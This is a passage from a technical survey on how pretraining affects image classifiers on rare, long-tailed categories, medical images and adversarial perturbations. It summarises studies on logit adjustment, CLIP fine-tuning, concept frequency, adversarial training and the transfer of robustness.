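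### Long-tailed benchmarks

Researchers study rare categories with long-tailed benchmarks, which are datasets where a few classes have many training images and most have few. Three are in wide use:

| Benchmark | Classes | Training images | Images per class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-LT | 1,000 kinds of object | 115,800 | 5 to 1,280 |
| Places-LT | 365 kinds of scene | 62,500 | 5 to 4,980 |
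| iNaturalist 2018 | 8,142 species | 437,500 | 2 to 1,000 |

The test sets give every class equal weight, so a classifier can't get a good score by doing well on the common classes alone. Papers usually also report accuracy separately for head classes (more than 100 training images), medium classes (20 to 100) and tail classes (fewer than 20).

ImageNet-LT and Places-LT are subsets of larger collections, with images removed to create the imbalance. Many of their tail classes are ordinary objects and scenes that are rare in the benchmark but common on the web. In iNaturalist, the imbalance comes from how often people photograph each species, so a species with two training images probably has few images elsewhere too.

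### Logit adjustment

A classifier trained on 990 cars and 10 carts learns how common the two classes are as well as what they look like. If a picture is unclear, guessing "car" keeps the average loss low. This makes sense if carts will be just as rare when the classifier is deployed and missing a cart is no worse than missing a car. Otherwise, engineers may want to remove this bias toward "car", and logit adjustment is a standard way to do it.

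For each class $k$, the network computes a score $z_k$, called a logit. Logit adjustment adds the logarithm of the class's share of the training data, $P(y=k)$, to this score during training. For an image $x$ of class $j$, the loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}(x, y=j) = -\log \frac{\exp\left(z_j + \log P(y=j)\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left(z_k + \log P(y=k)\right)}$$

Suppose the network gives "car" and "cart" the same score for an unclear picture of a cart. With the ordinary loss, the probability of "cart" is 50% and the loss is 0.69. With logit adjustment, the car's score changes by log 0.99 ≈ −0.01 and the cart's by log 0.01 ≈ −4.61, so the probability of "cart" is 1% and the loss is 4.61. To get back to 50%, the network must score the cart about 4.6 higher than the car. Engineers leave out the added terms once the classifier is in use, so the cart keeps that higher score.

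If training succeeds perfectly, $z_k$ equals $\log P(x \mid y=k)$ plus a constant that is the same for all classes, so it measures how likely the image $x$ is among members of class $k$, regardless of how common the class is. But this assumes that the training images of each class have the same distribution as the images of that class that the classifier is later used on, which is doubtful for a class with five training images.

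Logit adjustment also lowers accuracy on common classes. *SciLT* (Chen and Su, 2026) trained a small network from scratch on NIH-Chest, a collection of chest X-rays. Logit adjustment raised the network's mean class accuracy, which weights every disease equally, from 13.6% to 24.6%, but its overall accuracy fell from 41.0% to 22.2% because the test set had the same imbalance as the training data. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to miss a rare disease than a common one.

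### Full fine-tuning and the tail

*LIFT+* (Shi, Wei and Li, 2025) compares ways of adapting CLIP to long-tailed data. Full fine-tuning gave lower overall accuracy than training only a new classifier on CLIP's fixed features, with 71.6% against 73.6% on ImageNet-LT and 46.6% against 48.4% on Places-LT. Fine-tuning improved accuracy on common (head) classes, but its losses on rare (tail) classes outweighed the gain, even with logit adjustment.

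Their explanation is a form of the feature distortion described in the previous section that mainly affects classes with few images. They measured how similar the average features of different classes were, and how close each image's features were to the average of its own class. Full fine-tuning made the class averages almost orthogonal, which should make the classes easier to separate. But in the tail classes, the training images clustered around their average differently from the test images, plausibly because a flexible network can fit five training images by using details that new images of the class don't share.

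Logit adjustment doesn't correct for this because it assumes that, within each class, an image's features are as probable among the training images as among the test images. Let $\zeta_j$ be the first probability divided by the second for class $j$. Shi and colleagues show that the training loss in effect contains an extra $\log \zeta_j$ in the score of class $j$. If $\zeta_j$ is greater than 1 for a tail class, the loss is too low, and training corrects too little for the class's rarity. For example, a ratio of 10 for the cart would add 2.3 to its score in training, cancelling half of the 4.6 that logit adjustment was meant to give it.

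Tail classes have too few images to measure $\zeta_j$ directly, so the clustering of the features served as a stand-in. The derivation therefore gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

A more direct test was to fine-tune only some of the network's weights. Training about 0.1% to 2% of them worked best, matching full fine-tuning on common classes and beating it on rare ones. Training a larger share tended to lower accuracy, even with the best learning rate for each share. Because the choice of weights was arbitrary, the benefit seems to come from limiting how much of the network can change. Adding small trainable modules to the frozen network worked even better.

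Lightweight fine-tuning may not remove the mismatch. Peng, Zhang and Cheung (2025), in *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition*, used class descriptions to guide lightweight fine-tuning and found that this helped head classes more than tail classes. They argue that training and test images of tail classes still differ because a few images show only some of the forms a class can take. On this view, changing fewer weights avoids some damage but can't make up for the missing forms. They also add a further correction to the loss.

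### Where the gain on tail classes comes from

LIFT+ is also the name of the full method that Shi and colleagues built on lightweight fine-tuning. They compare it with LiVT, which uses a network of the same architecture but without CLIP's pretraining. The accuracies, in per cent, are:

| Benchmark | Method | All classes | Head | Medium | Tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet-LT | LiVT | 60.9 | 73.6 | 56.4 | 41.0 |
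| ImageNet-LT | LIFT+ | 77.0 | 79.9 | 76.1 | 71.7 |
| Places-LT | LiVT | 40.8 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 27.5 |
| Places-LT | LIFT+ | 51.5 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 51.6 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | LiVT | 76.1 | 78.9 | 76.5 | 74.8 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | LIFT+ | 79.2 | 73.0 | 79.1 | 80.8 |

On ImageNet-LT, LIFT+ is ahead of LiVT by 6 points on head classes and 31 on tail classes. On Places-LT, it is ahead by 3 and 24 points. However, the paper lists LiVT there among methods that start from ImageNet weights, so the Places-LT result is not a comparison with training from scratch. Chen and Su conclude from comparisons like these that fine-tuning a pretrained model helps tail classes most on everyday images.

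Shi and colleagues found that training a classifier on frozen CLIP features improved mainly the head classes and hardly helped the tail. This seems to contradict Chen and Su's result, but the two studies used different baselines. Shi and colleagues compared their classifier with zero-shot CLIP, whereas Chen and Su compared fine-tuned models with LiVT. LiVT does badly on tail classes because it has only a few images of each to learn from. Zero-shot CLIP uses no task images, so its accuracy on a class doesn't depend on how many there are, and it already beat most older methods on ImageNet-LT and Places-LT. Training on task images then helps most in the classes with the most images. The two findings are therefore compatible. On everyday images, most of the tail's gain comes from pretraining itself, and further training mostly helps the head.

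LIFT+ also uses the class names, setting the classifier's initial weights for each class to CLIP's text features for a phrase such as "a photo of a cart". If the cart class has five training images, its weights start from what CLIP learned about carts from captions rather than from an average of those five images.

On iNaturalist, the overall gain from pretraining is only about 3 points, which Chen and Su call marginal. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points on tail species but fell by 5.9 on head species. The gain on tail species is far smaller than the gains on rare classes in the other two benchmarks. This fits with the performance of zero-shot CLIP, which, before any training on the task, was good at telling kingdoms and phyla apart but poor at naming species.

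The choice of pretraining data matters too. When Shi and colleagues started from a model pretrained on ImageNet-21k instead of CLIP, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 81.1% on iNaturalist but fell from 51.5% to 48.1% on Places-LT. ImageNet-21k's many labelled categories of plants and animals may explain the difference. However, the two models were also trained differently, and only CLIP could supply text features for the classifier.

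### Medical images

Chen and Su then turned to medical images, which differ more from ordinary web photographs. They used NIH-Chest, ISIC (images of skin lesions) and Blood (microscope images of white blood cells). On each, they compared a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with a CLIP model adapted by lightweight fine-tuning. With logit adjustment in both cases, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Dataset | From scratch, overall | Fine-tuned, overall | From scratch, mean class | Fine-tuned, mean class |
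| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIH-Chest | 22.2 | 19.7 | 24.6 | 20.8 |
| ISIC | 66.5 | 71.1 | 65.9 | 72.4 |
| Blood | 93.8 | 97.6 | 95.8 | 98.2 |

The fine-tuned model did better on skin lesions and blood cells but worse on chest X-rays. With the ordinary loss, it misclassified every test image in the rarest group of chest diseases. Logit adjustment raised its accuracy on that group to 11.3%.

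The two networks had different architectures, so it is hard to tell how much of this is due to pretraining. ResNet-18 is a small convolutional network, and the CLIP model was a ViT-B/16, a transformer several times its size. The X-ray result might partly reflect an architecture that suits X-rays, and the gains on the other datasets might partly reflect a larger network. Training the same network with and without pretraining would better isolate its effect. Chen and Su also leave repeated runs with different random seeds to future work, so the smaller differences could be noise.

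SciLT, the paper's proposed method, combines features from the last two layers. On NIH-Chest, it raised the fine-tuned model's overall accuracy to 36.3%, but its mean class accuracy was 18.8%. The small network trained from scratch had a mean class accuracy of 24.6%, higher than any of the fine-tuned CLIP models tested.

An obvious response is to pretrain on X-rays instead of web photographs. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition where many of the leading teams did this. The organisers supplied 142,928 chest X-rays, with labels for 30 findings taken from radiology reports, and tested the entries on 1,400 images that radiologists had annotated. All six teams in the summary of this task used pretrained networks, and at least three of those teams had pretrained on other collections of chest X-rays, one on more than 700,000 images.

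The best entry had a mean average precision of 0.585, where 1 is perfect. Average precision measures how well a system ranks the images that show a finding above those that don't. Performance fell steadily from common findings to very rare ones, with a large gap for every team. Part of such a gap can come from the measure, because a random ranking's average precision roughly equals the share of images that show the finding, and that share is lower for rare findings.

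A second task covered six findings, such as goiter and scoliosis, for which the teams could not use labelled training images. The best system scored 0.432, and the third-placed system scored only 0.224. Dong and colleagues point out that the competition compares whole systems that differ in many ways, so it can't isolate the effect of pretraining. But the results suggest that pretraining on the right kind of image leaves much of the problem with rare diseases unsolved.

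### Concept frequency in the pretraining data

If pretraining helps with carts because the web has many pictures of them, accuracy on a concept should rise with the number of its examples in the pretraining data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, looked for this relationship across 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets. They searched five pretraining datasets of 3 million to 400 million captioned images, and counted an image as an example of a concept only if the caption mentioned it and an image-tagging model detected it. They then grouped the concepts by frequency and compared the groups' average performance for 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators.

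Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency. For a classifier, this means

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10} n$$

where $n$ is the number of pretraining examples of the concept and $b$ is the gain in percentage points from ten times as many.

Suppose $b$ is 10 and a model gets 20% on a concept with 100 examples. It would get 30% with 1,000 examples and 60% with a million, which is 10,000 times as many as it started with. If developers got them by collecting more of the web at random, a dataset of 400 million images would have to grow to 4 trillion. The slope of 10 points is only an illustration, and real slopes vary between models and tasks, but with any straight line of this kind, large gains on rare concepts require many times more data.

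Switching to a different web dataset may not help much either, because concepts that are rare in one are usually rare in the others. Concept frequencies were strongly correlated between datasets, with coefficients from 0.63 to 0.97, even though the developers had collected and filtered the data differently. More than two thirds of the concepts had almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the datasets.

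Udandarao and colleagues also built a test set called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the least frequent concepts, such as wormsnake, tropical kingbird and eggnog. The 40 CLIP models they tested were up to 20 points less accurate on it than on ImageNet. The gap was smaller for larger models. Among these, each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet was associated with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

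### Whether frequency causes the difference

The trend might instead arise because a concept with more examples in the pretraining data is also more likely to have some that closely resemble the test images. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues used a model trained on a 200-million-image dataset without the 50 million images most similar to the test sets. Accuracy dropped substantially, but the trend remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic images with a different mix of concepts.

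These checks make the trend more credible, but they don't vary the frequency of one concept while keeping everything else the same. Rare concepts may be harder to recognize for reasons other than their frequency. For example, a tropical kingbird is easier to misidentify than a pizza because it looks much like several other birds. The tagging model may also miscount rare concepts, and averages over groups hide how far individual concepts lie from the trend line.

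*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy on an ImageNet class depended less on the class's frequency for CLIP than for models trained in the ordinary way on labelled images, and that CLIP's dependence weakened as its pretraining data grew. These findings are the best reason not to treat the trend as a fixed law.

They traced part of this to CLIP matching images with captions within one batch at a time. In their experiments, a batch of 1,024 images contained only about 600 of the 1,000 classes, so a rare class did not have to compete with every common class at every step. When they changed ordinary training so that the network chose among a random subset of the classes at each step, its bias towards common classes fell to about the level of a CLIP model trained on simple captions. More descriptive captions reduced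 CLIP's bias further.

So how much rare data harms a model's performance depends on the training method, and developers may be able to get more from the same examples. But Wen and colleagues' results don't refute the trend, because group averages can lie close to a line even if frequency only weakly predicts the accuracy of individual classes. They too found that extreme imbalance makes models more biased.

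Later studies extend the trend to combinations of concepts. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that the separate frequencies of two objects predict how well CLIP handles them together. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tests CLIP on synthetic images that pair an ImageNet object with another object. Accuracy correlated with how much more often than chance the concepts occurred together in the pretraining captions (r = 0.99), with an accuracy gap of 18%. For cases like the pedestrian walking a bicycle, many separate examples of pedestrians and bicycles may therefore not be enough.

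A low count in the training data is a warning sign, but it doesn't guarantee failure, at least in language models. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that a model given five examples was right 84% of the time on one relation, the names of star constellations, although the paired terms occurred together only about 21 times on average in its training data.

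### Newer models on rare species and diseases

Newer multimodal models take images and text as input and produce text. They were trained on more data than most of these CLIP models, but tests of them on rare categories are harder to interpret.

*FishNet++* (2025) tested how well openly available models could identify fish from photographs, with 35,133 species to choose from. All of the models had serious difficulty. Qwen2.5-VL, a multimodal language model, did best on frequent species, but SigLIP, a CLIP-style model, did best on rare ones.

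The results for rare diseases look better. *MMRareBench* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on published case reports covering 403 rare diseases. On diagnosis, Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 76.6 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 75.9. But the models received a written account of each case as well as the images, so the scores don't measure how well they recognise a rare disease from images alone. The paper also doesn't compare these scores with scores on common diseases. The case reports date from 2005 to 2025, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. Ning and colleagues removed the diagnosis from the text of each case, but a model that had seen the original report in training could still know the diagnosis.

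These diseases are rare among patients, but doctors have written about them. Good results on them are therefore weak evidence that pretraining helps with conditions that the medical literature hardly covers.

Specialised medical training had mixed effects. On diagnosis, the best medical model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 52.0. The best openly available general model scored 58.1 but had 235 billion parameters, and a 30-billion-parameter general model from the same family scored 46.9. Medical training may therefore help with diagnosis at a given size. On questions that required combining evidence from several images, the medical model scored 6.1, against 36.9 for the 30-billion-parameter general model.

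An engineer can quickly check whether pretraining covers a rare category by trying zero-shot classification on the few images available, with several wordings of the category's name. If the model gets eight out of ten right, lightweight fine-tuning with logit adjustment is a sensible next step. If it gets one out of ten, the model may not have learned the name even though its features are useful, so a linear probe is still worth trying. If the probe also fails on held-out images, the engineer probably needs more examples, and if the category is rare on the web, these may have to come from the place where the classifier will be used.

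## Whether pretraining helps against adversarial inputs

Ordinary pretraining does little to protect a classifier from deliberate attempts to fool it. Pretraining that includes simulated attacks can help a good deal, but it takes far more computing power and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs somewhat. It also protects mainly against the kind of attack that the developers simulated.

### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

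To measure a classifier's resistance to attack, researchers first decide what the attacker may do. For images, they usually let the attacker change every pixel slightly. A colour image has three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel. With a limit of 8/255, the attacker may raise or lower each number by up to 8, which usually leaves the object easy for a person to recognise.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier gets right whatever the attacker does within the limit. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define the corresponding error as

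$$\mathbb{P}\left[\exists\, x' \in \mathcal{B}(x) : f(x') \neq y\right]$$

where $\mathcal{B}(x)$ is the set of all permitted versions of the input $x$. A single permitted version that fools the classifier is enough for the input to count as an error. Robust accuracy therefore can't be higher than ordinary accuracy, and it can't rise when the limit is looser.

Researchers can't test every permitted version of an image, so they run an attack algorithm and count the images the classifier still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound on the classifier's robustness, because a better attack might fool it on more images. Many proposed defences seemed effective at first but failed against stronger attacks.

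The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, which looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on the worst permitted version of each training example:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \text{loss}(\theta, x')\right]$$

Here $\|x'-x\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number, and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on that change. The inner maximum represents the attacker and the outer minimum represents the developer. The algorithm takes a training image, changes each number slightly in the direction that would raise the loss, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. It repeats this several times, often ten, before updating the weights on the altered image. Because the weights have changed, it has to craft new attacks at the next step.

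Adversarial training is slow. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier measurement in which a small network took one hour to train on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and more than 20 hours with adversarial training.

### Why robust classification needs more data

In 2018, an adversarially trained network could resist attack on all of its CIFAR-10 training images but on only 47% of the test images. Its ordinary test accuracy was about 87%, so it had learned to recognise the objects, but not robustly. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that 50,000 training images were too few, and they proved that in a simple setting robust classification needs many more examples than ordinary classification.

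In this model, each input is a list of $d$ numbers, made by adding random noise to the average list for its class. Suppose $d$ is 10,000 and each number averages 1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with noise of standard deviation 5. The learner isn't given these averages. It flips the signs of the examples from the second class, averages all its examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

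With a single training example, each weight is 1 plus noise of about 5, but the noise mostly cancels out over 10,000 numbers. For a new input from the first class, the score averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it almost always has the correct, positive sign.

Suppose an attacker can change each number by 0.5, a tenth of the natural noise. The attacker lowers every number with a positive weight and raises every number with a negative one, so every change lowers the score. The total drop is 0.5 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum is about 40,700, mostly because of noise in the weights, so the score falls by about 20,300 to around −10,300, and the classifier is wrong nearly every time. With 25 training examples, the noise in each weight shrinks to 1 and the sum to about 11,700. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 5,800, and it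 stays well above zero.

Schmidt and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on the number of examples $n$ that a robust classifier needs when the noise is just low enough for one example to give good ordinary accuracy. Up to constants, these are

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\lesssim\; n \;\lesssim\; \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

For a fixed limit $\varepsilon$, robust classification therefore needs about $\sqrt{d}$ times as many examples as ordinary classification. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the factor would be about 55, ignoring constants. The lower bound holds for every learning algorithm, even if the attacker uses one fixed change per class and never looks at the classifier.

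But the size of the gap depends on the data. In a second model, every number is 1 or −1 and the noise flips some of them. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each number to 1 or −1 needs no more examples to be robust than to be accurate on ordinary inputs, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. Schmidt and colleagues think this is why researchers had already reached about 90% robust accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Rounding doesn't work this way for photographs, because their pixels take many values in between.

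The strongest case for bringing in outside data is that a training set can be large enough for ordinary accuracy and still be dozens of times too small for robustness, and few teams could label that many more examples. However, the theorem is about the number of examples from the task itself, so experiments are needed to show whether other images can take their place.

### Pretraining with attacks

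Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, ran such an experiment, partly in reply to He and colleagues' finding that pretraining often adds no accuracy. They shrank the ImageNet photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR images, and pretrained a network on them with adversarial training. They then continued adversarial training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for five passes through the data, compared with 100 for a network that started from scratch. With a limit of 8/255, the accuracies in per cent were:

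| Training | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, from scratch | 96.0 | 0.0 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3 | 45.8 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Adversarial pretraining, then adversarial fine-tuning | 87.1 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 33.5 |

Adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 points on CIFAR-100 but did not change ordinary accuracy, so a test of ordinary accuracy alone would have missed the benefit.

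The attacks during pretraining were essential, because pretraining without them gave no substantial robustness. Pretraining with targeted attacks, which push an image towards one chosen wrong class instead of any wrong answer, didn't either.

Two further tests suggest that the robust features are fairly general. Hendrycks and colleagues removed 153 ImageNet classes related to those in CIFAR-10 and repeated the experiment with a smaller network. Robust accuracy fell by only about one point, so the benefit did not depend on pretraining with classes related to those in CIFAR-10. In the second test, they froze all but the final layer of the pretrained network and trained that layer on adversarial CIFAR images. This gave 46.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 26.1% on CIFAR-100, slightly better than adversarially training a whole network from scratch.

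In the same paper, Hendrycks and colleagues also tested rare categories by removing training images from some CIFAR classes until the largest class had 20 times as many as the smallest. At the most severe imbalance they tested, the error on minority classes in CIFAR-10 was 26.0% for a network trained from scratch, 21.7% for the best of three standard methods for handling imbalance, and 8.8% for a pretrained network. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 72.0%, 61.0% and 41.8%. The CIFAR-100 minority classes had as few as 25 images, but they are everyday things such as animals and vehicles, for which the previous section's evidence also favours pretraining. Removing the related ImageNet classes raised the overall error on CIFAR-10 by only 2.1 points, so general features seem to provide much of the gain.

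### Where robust accuracy stands now

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen considerably since 2019. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected all 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard, which tests them with AutoAttack, a combination of four strong attacks. Among CIFAR-10 entries up to 2024, the most robust model at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 had an ordinary accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, so it still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack.

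Averages over all the listed models are much lower:

| Test set and limit | Models | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column compares each model with an ordinary model of the same architecture, or of a closely related architecture for many of the CIFAR models. When Bunzel kept only exact matches, the loss on CIFAR-100 fell to 14.0 points, while the loss on CIFAR-10 hardly changed.

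More training data contributed to the progress, but it is hard to say how much, because the most robust CIFAR-10 model is also far deeper than the one Hendrycks and colleagues used, and training methods have improved. Many developers now add synthetic images made by a generative model. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with zero to 50 million synthetic images, the upper figure being a thousand times the size of the original training set, and concluded that adding more remains important. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with the size of the model and dataset but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fool people. Poor synthetic images limited the benefit of adding more.

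These results support Schmidt and colleagues' view that classifiers need more data to become robust. But the extra data help because developers use them in adversarial training. In Hendrycks and colleagues' table, the network trained without adversarial training classified 96% of images correctly, but none under attack.

Transfer learning may reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy that comes with adversarial training. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared ImageNet models, pretrained with and without attacks, on 12 other classification tasks. A linear probe on the adversarially pretrained features classified 95.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 81.3% for ordinary features. On the other tasks, the gains ranged from almost nothing to 21 points. After full fine-tuning, the differences were mostly under two points,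 and the ordinary model was very slightly ahead on two of the tasks.

This is surprising because the adversarially trained models were less accurate on ImageNet itself. One hypothesis is that they rely on features more like those people use. For most tasks, though, the best results came from training against very small changes, with a size limit about a tenth of the one that worked best for CIFAR. Salman and colleagues chose these limits to maximize accuracy on ordinary inputs, so the models that transfer best may not be the ones that resist strong attacks.

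### Fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model

Because adversarial training takes so much computation, many engineers will start from a model pretrained without adversarial inputs. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) tracked how robust accuracy changes as such a model learns a new task. They fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million labelled images to produce 231 models, using seven methods: full fine-tuning, a linear probe and five kinds of lightweight fine-tuning. None used adversarial training.

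On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, ordinary accuracy rose to about 90% within 1,000 training steps for four of the methods, including full fine-tuning. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell steadily to about 10% by the end of training.

Li and colleagues suggest that the model first uses its general pretrained features, which improves both accuracies, and later learns details that help predict the new dataset's labels but that an attacker can easily change. The decline was gentlest on CIFAR-10, whose ten categories all appear in the pretraining data. It was steeper on sets of bird species and dog breeds, where the model must rely on finer details.

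These robust accuracies are low even though the attacks were very weak. The limit of 1/255 let the attacker change each pixel value by only 1, compared with 8 in the CIFAR experiments above. With the looser limit, the same models could only do worse. Stopping training early would therefore help little in practice, since even at peak robust accuracy the models failed on three quarters of the images under an almost invisible attack.

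The best method depended on the dataset. Li and colleagues scored each method on the best combinations of ordinary and robust accuracy it reached during training. A method that changes only the network's bias terms, which are constants added at each layer, scored highest on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Compacter, which adds small modules around the attention layers, scored highest on the other three datasets. Li and colleagues conclude that changing the whole network (full fine-tuning) or only its last layer (a linear probe) gives a poor balance between the two kinds of accuracy. That holds on average, but on Caltech-256 both scored higher than two of the lightweight methods.

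Accuracy under distribution shift followed a different pattern. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned on one style of image, such as clip art, and tested on others, accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose with ordinary accuracy and then stayed fairly level. Linear probes did worst, at 61% on average, and full fine-tuning did best, at 73%. Kumar and colleagues found that linear probes beat full fine-tuning on most of their shifts, possibly because their pretrained features suited the tasks better. Either way, an engineer can't infer performance under attack from performance under a natural shift.

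### When robustness transfers to a new task

If a pretrained model does resist attacks, a linear probe can inherit some of that resistance, and Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, worked out how much. Write the classifier as $f(x) = W g(x)$, where $g$ is the frozen network that computes the features and $W$ holds the weights of the new layer. An attack $\delta$ changes the input, the input changes the features, and the features change the scores. Let $s_j$ be the score of class $j$ for the unaltered input and $W_j$ the row of $W$ that produces it. The prediction for class $y$ can't change if, for every permitted $\delta$ and every rival class $j$,

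$$\frac{s_y - s_j}{\|W_y - W_j\|_2} \;\ge\; \|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2$$

The left side is the score of class $y$ minus the rival's score, divided by how strongly that difference responds to the features. The right side is how far the attack moves the features. Suppose "cart" scores 5, "car" scores 3 and the weights of the two classes differ by a vector of length 4. The margin is (5 − 3)/4 = 0.5, so no attack that moves the features by less than 0.5 can change the prediction from "cart" to "car".

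A companion result covers the average loss. For the usual classification loss, the average rise in loss under attack is at most

$$2 \times \max_i \|W_i\|_2 \times \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta} \|g(x_i+\delta) - g(x_i)\|_2$$

Nern and colleagues call the last factor the adversarial sensitivity score. An engineer can calculate it from unlabelled images before training anything.

Both guarantees are loose. For a network adversarially pretrained on CIFAR-100 with a linear probe for CIFAR-10, the second bound allows the loss to rise by about 8.6, but it rose by 0.74 under attack. The first condition guaranteed robustness for 13.4% of the test images, but 42.2% withstood the attack.

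The score was still useful for telling where robustness would transfer. The table gives ordinary accuracy and then robust accuracy, in per cent, for two adversarially pretrained networks on three new tasks:

| Pretraining data | New task | Sensitivity score before fine-tuning | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 |
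| CIFAR-100 | Clothing | 2.11 | 84.0 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Landscapes and buildings | 1.05 | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 |
| ImageNet | Clothing | 53.2 | 87.2 / 0.0 | 95.7 / 63.5 |
| ImageNet | Landscapes and buildings | 2.7 | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 |

The ImageNet network had a score of 1.27 on ImageNet. Its score was only a little higher on landscapes and buildings, where the linear probe stayed robust. The score was far higher on CIFAR-10 and on a set of small clothing pictures, which Nern and colleagues had to enlarge several times, and the probe lost most or all of its robustness. Ordinary accuracy did not reveal this loss, since the probe on clothing got 87.2% of normal pictures right and none under attack.

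Full fine-tuning changes the features, so the score no longer predicts the outcome. It destroyed most of the CIFAR-100 network's robustness on two of the three tasks, but restored a good deal of the ImageNet network's robustness on the two small-image tasks. Training a probe and then fine-tuning, which worked well under distribution shift, gave the ImageNet network its best robust accuracy on all three tasks but left the CIFAR-100 network with 1.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. An engineer with a robust pretrained model should therefore measure robust accuracy after each method.

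### A proof that attacks in pretraining are necessary

In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) studies whether a model that learns in context can transfer its robustness to tasks it has never seen, without further adversarial training. The labelled examples in the prompt are unaltered, and the attacker changes only the input to be classified.

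Ordinary training can make a classifier rely heavily on features that an attacker can easily change. Suppose an input has two features. In one class, the first averages 1 with a variance of 1, and the second averages 0.1 with a variance of 0.01. In the other class, the averages are -1 and -0.1, with the same variances. Both features are equally informative because each average is one standard deviation from zero. The best ordinary classifier weights each feature by its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. But an attacker can bring the second feature's average to zero by shifting it only 0.1, and the weight of 10 magnifies the effect of that shift.

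The best robust classifier divides each average by its variance plus a constant $\tau$ that grows with the size of the attack. If the attacker can move the input by a distance of 0.3, $\tau$ is about 0.4, and the weights become 0.71 and 0.24. The results are:

| Classifier | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best ordinary weights (1, 10) | 92% | 24% |
| Best robust weights (0.71, 0.24) | 85% | 76% |

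More data would not help the first classifier, because it already has the best possible weights for the goal it was given.

Kumano proves that the same thing happens to a linear transformer, a simplified version of the networks behind language models. After adversarial pretraining on $T$ tasks, a model that sees $N$ examples of a new task has a robust error above the best achievable by at most the order of

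$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

The excess disappears with enough pretraining tasks and examples, but with ordinary pretraining a fixed excess remains even when both numbers are infinite, unless the informative features all have the same variance. In that case there is no fixed excess, because the best ordinary and best robust weights point in the same direction.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

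- Every task has two classes with Gaussian inputs, and all tasks share the same averages and variances, apart from a random rotation of the features.
- The attacker can't move an input far enough to cancel the average difference between the classes.
- The transformer has at least as many layers as there are distinct variances among the informative features.
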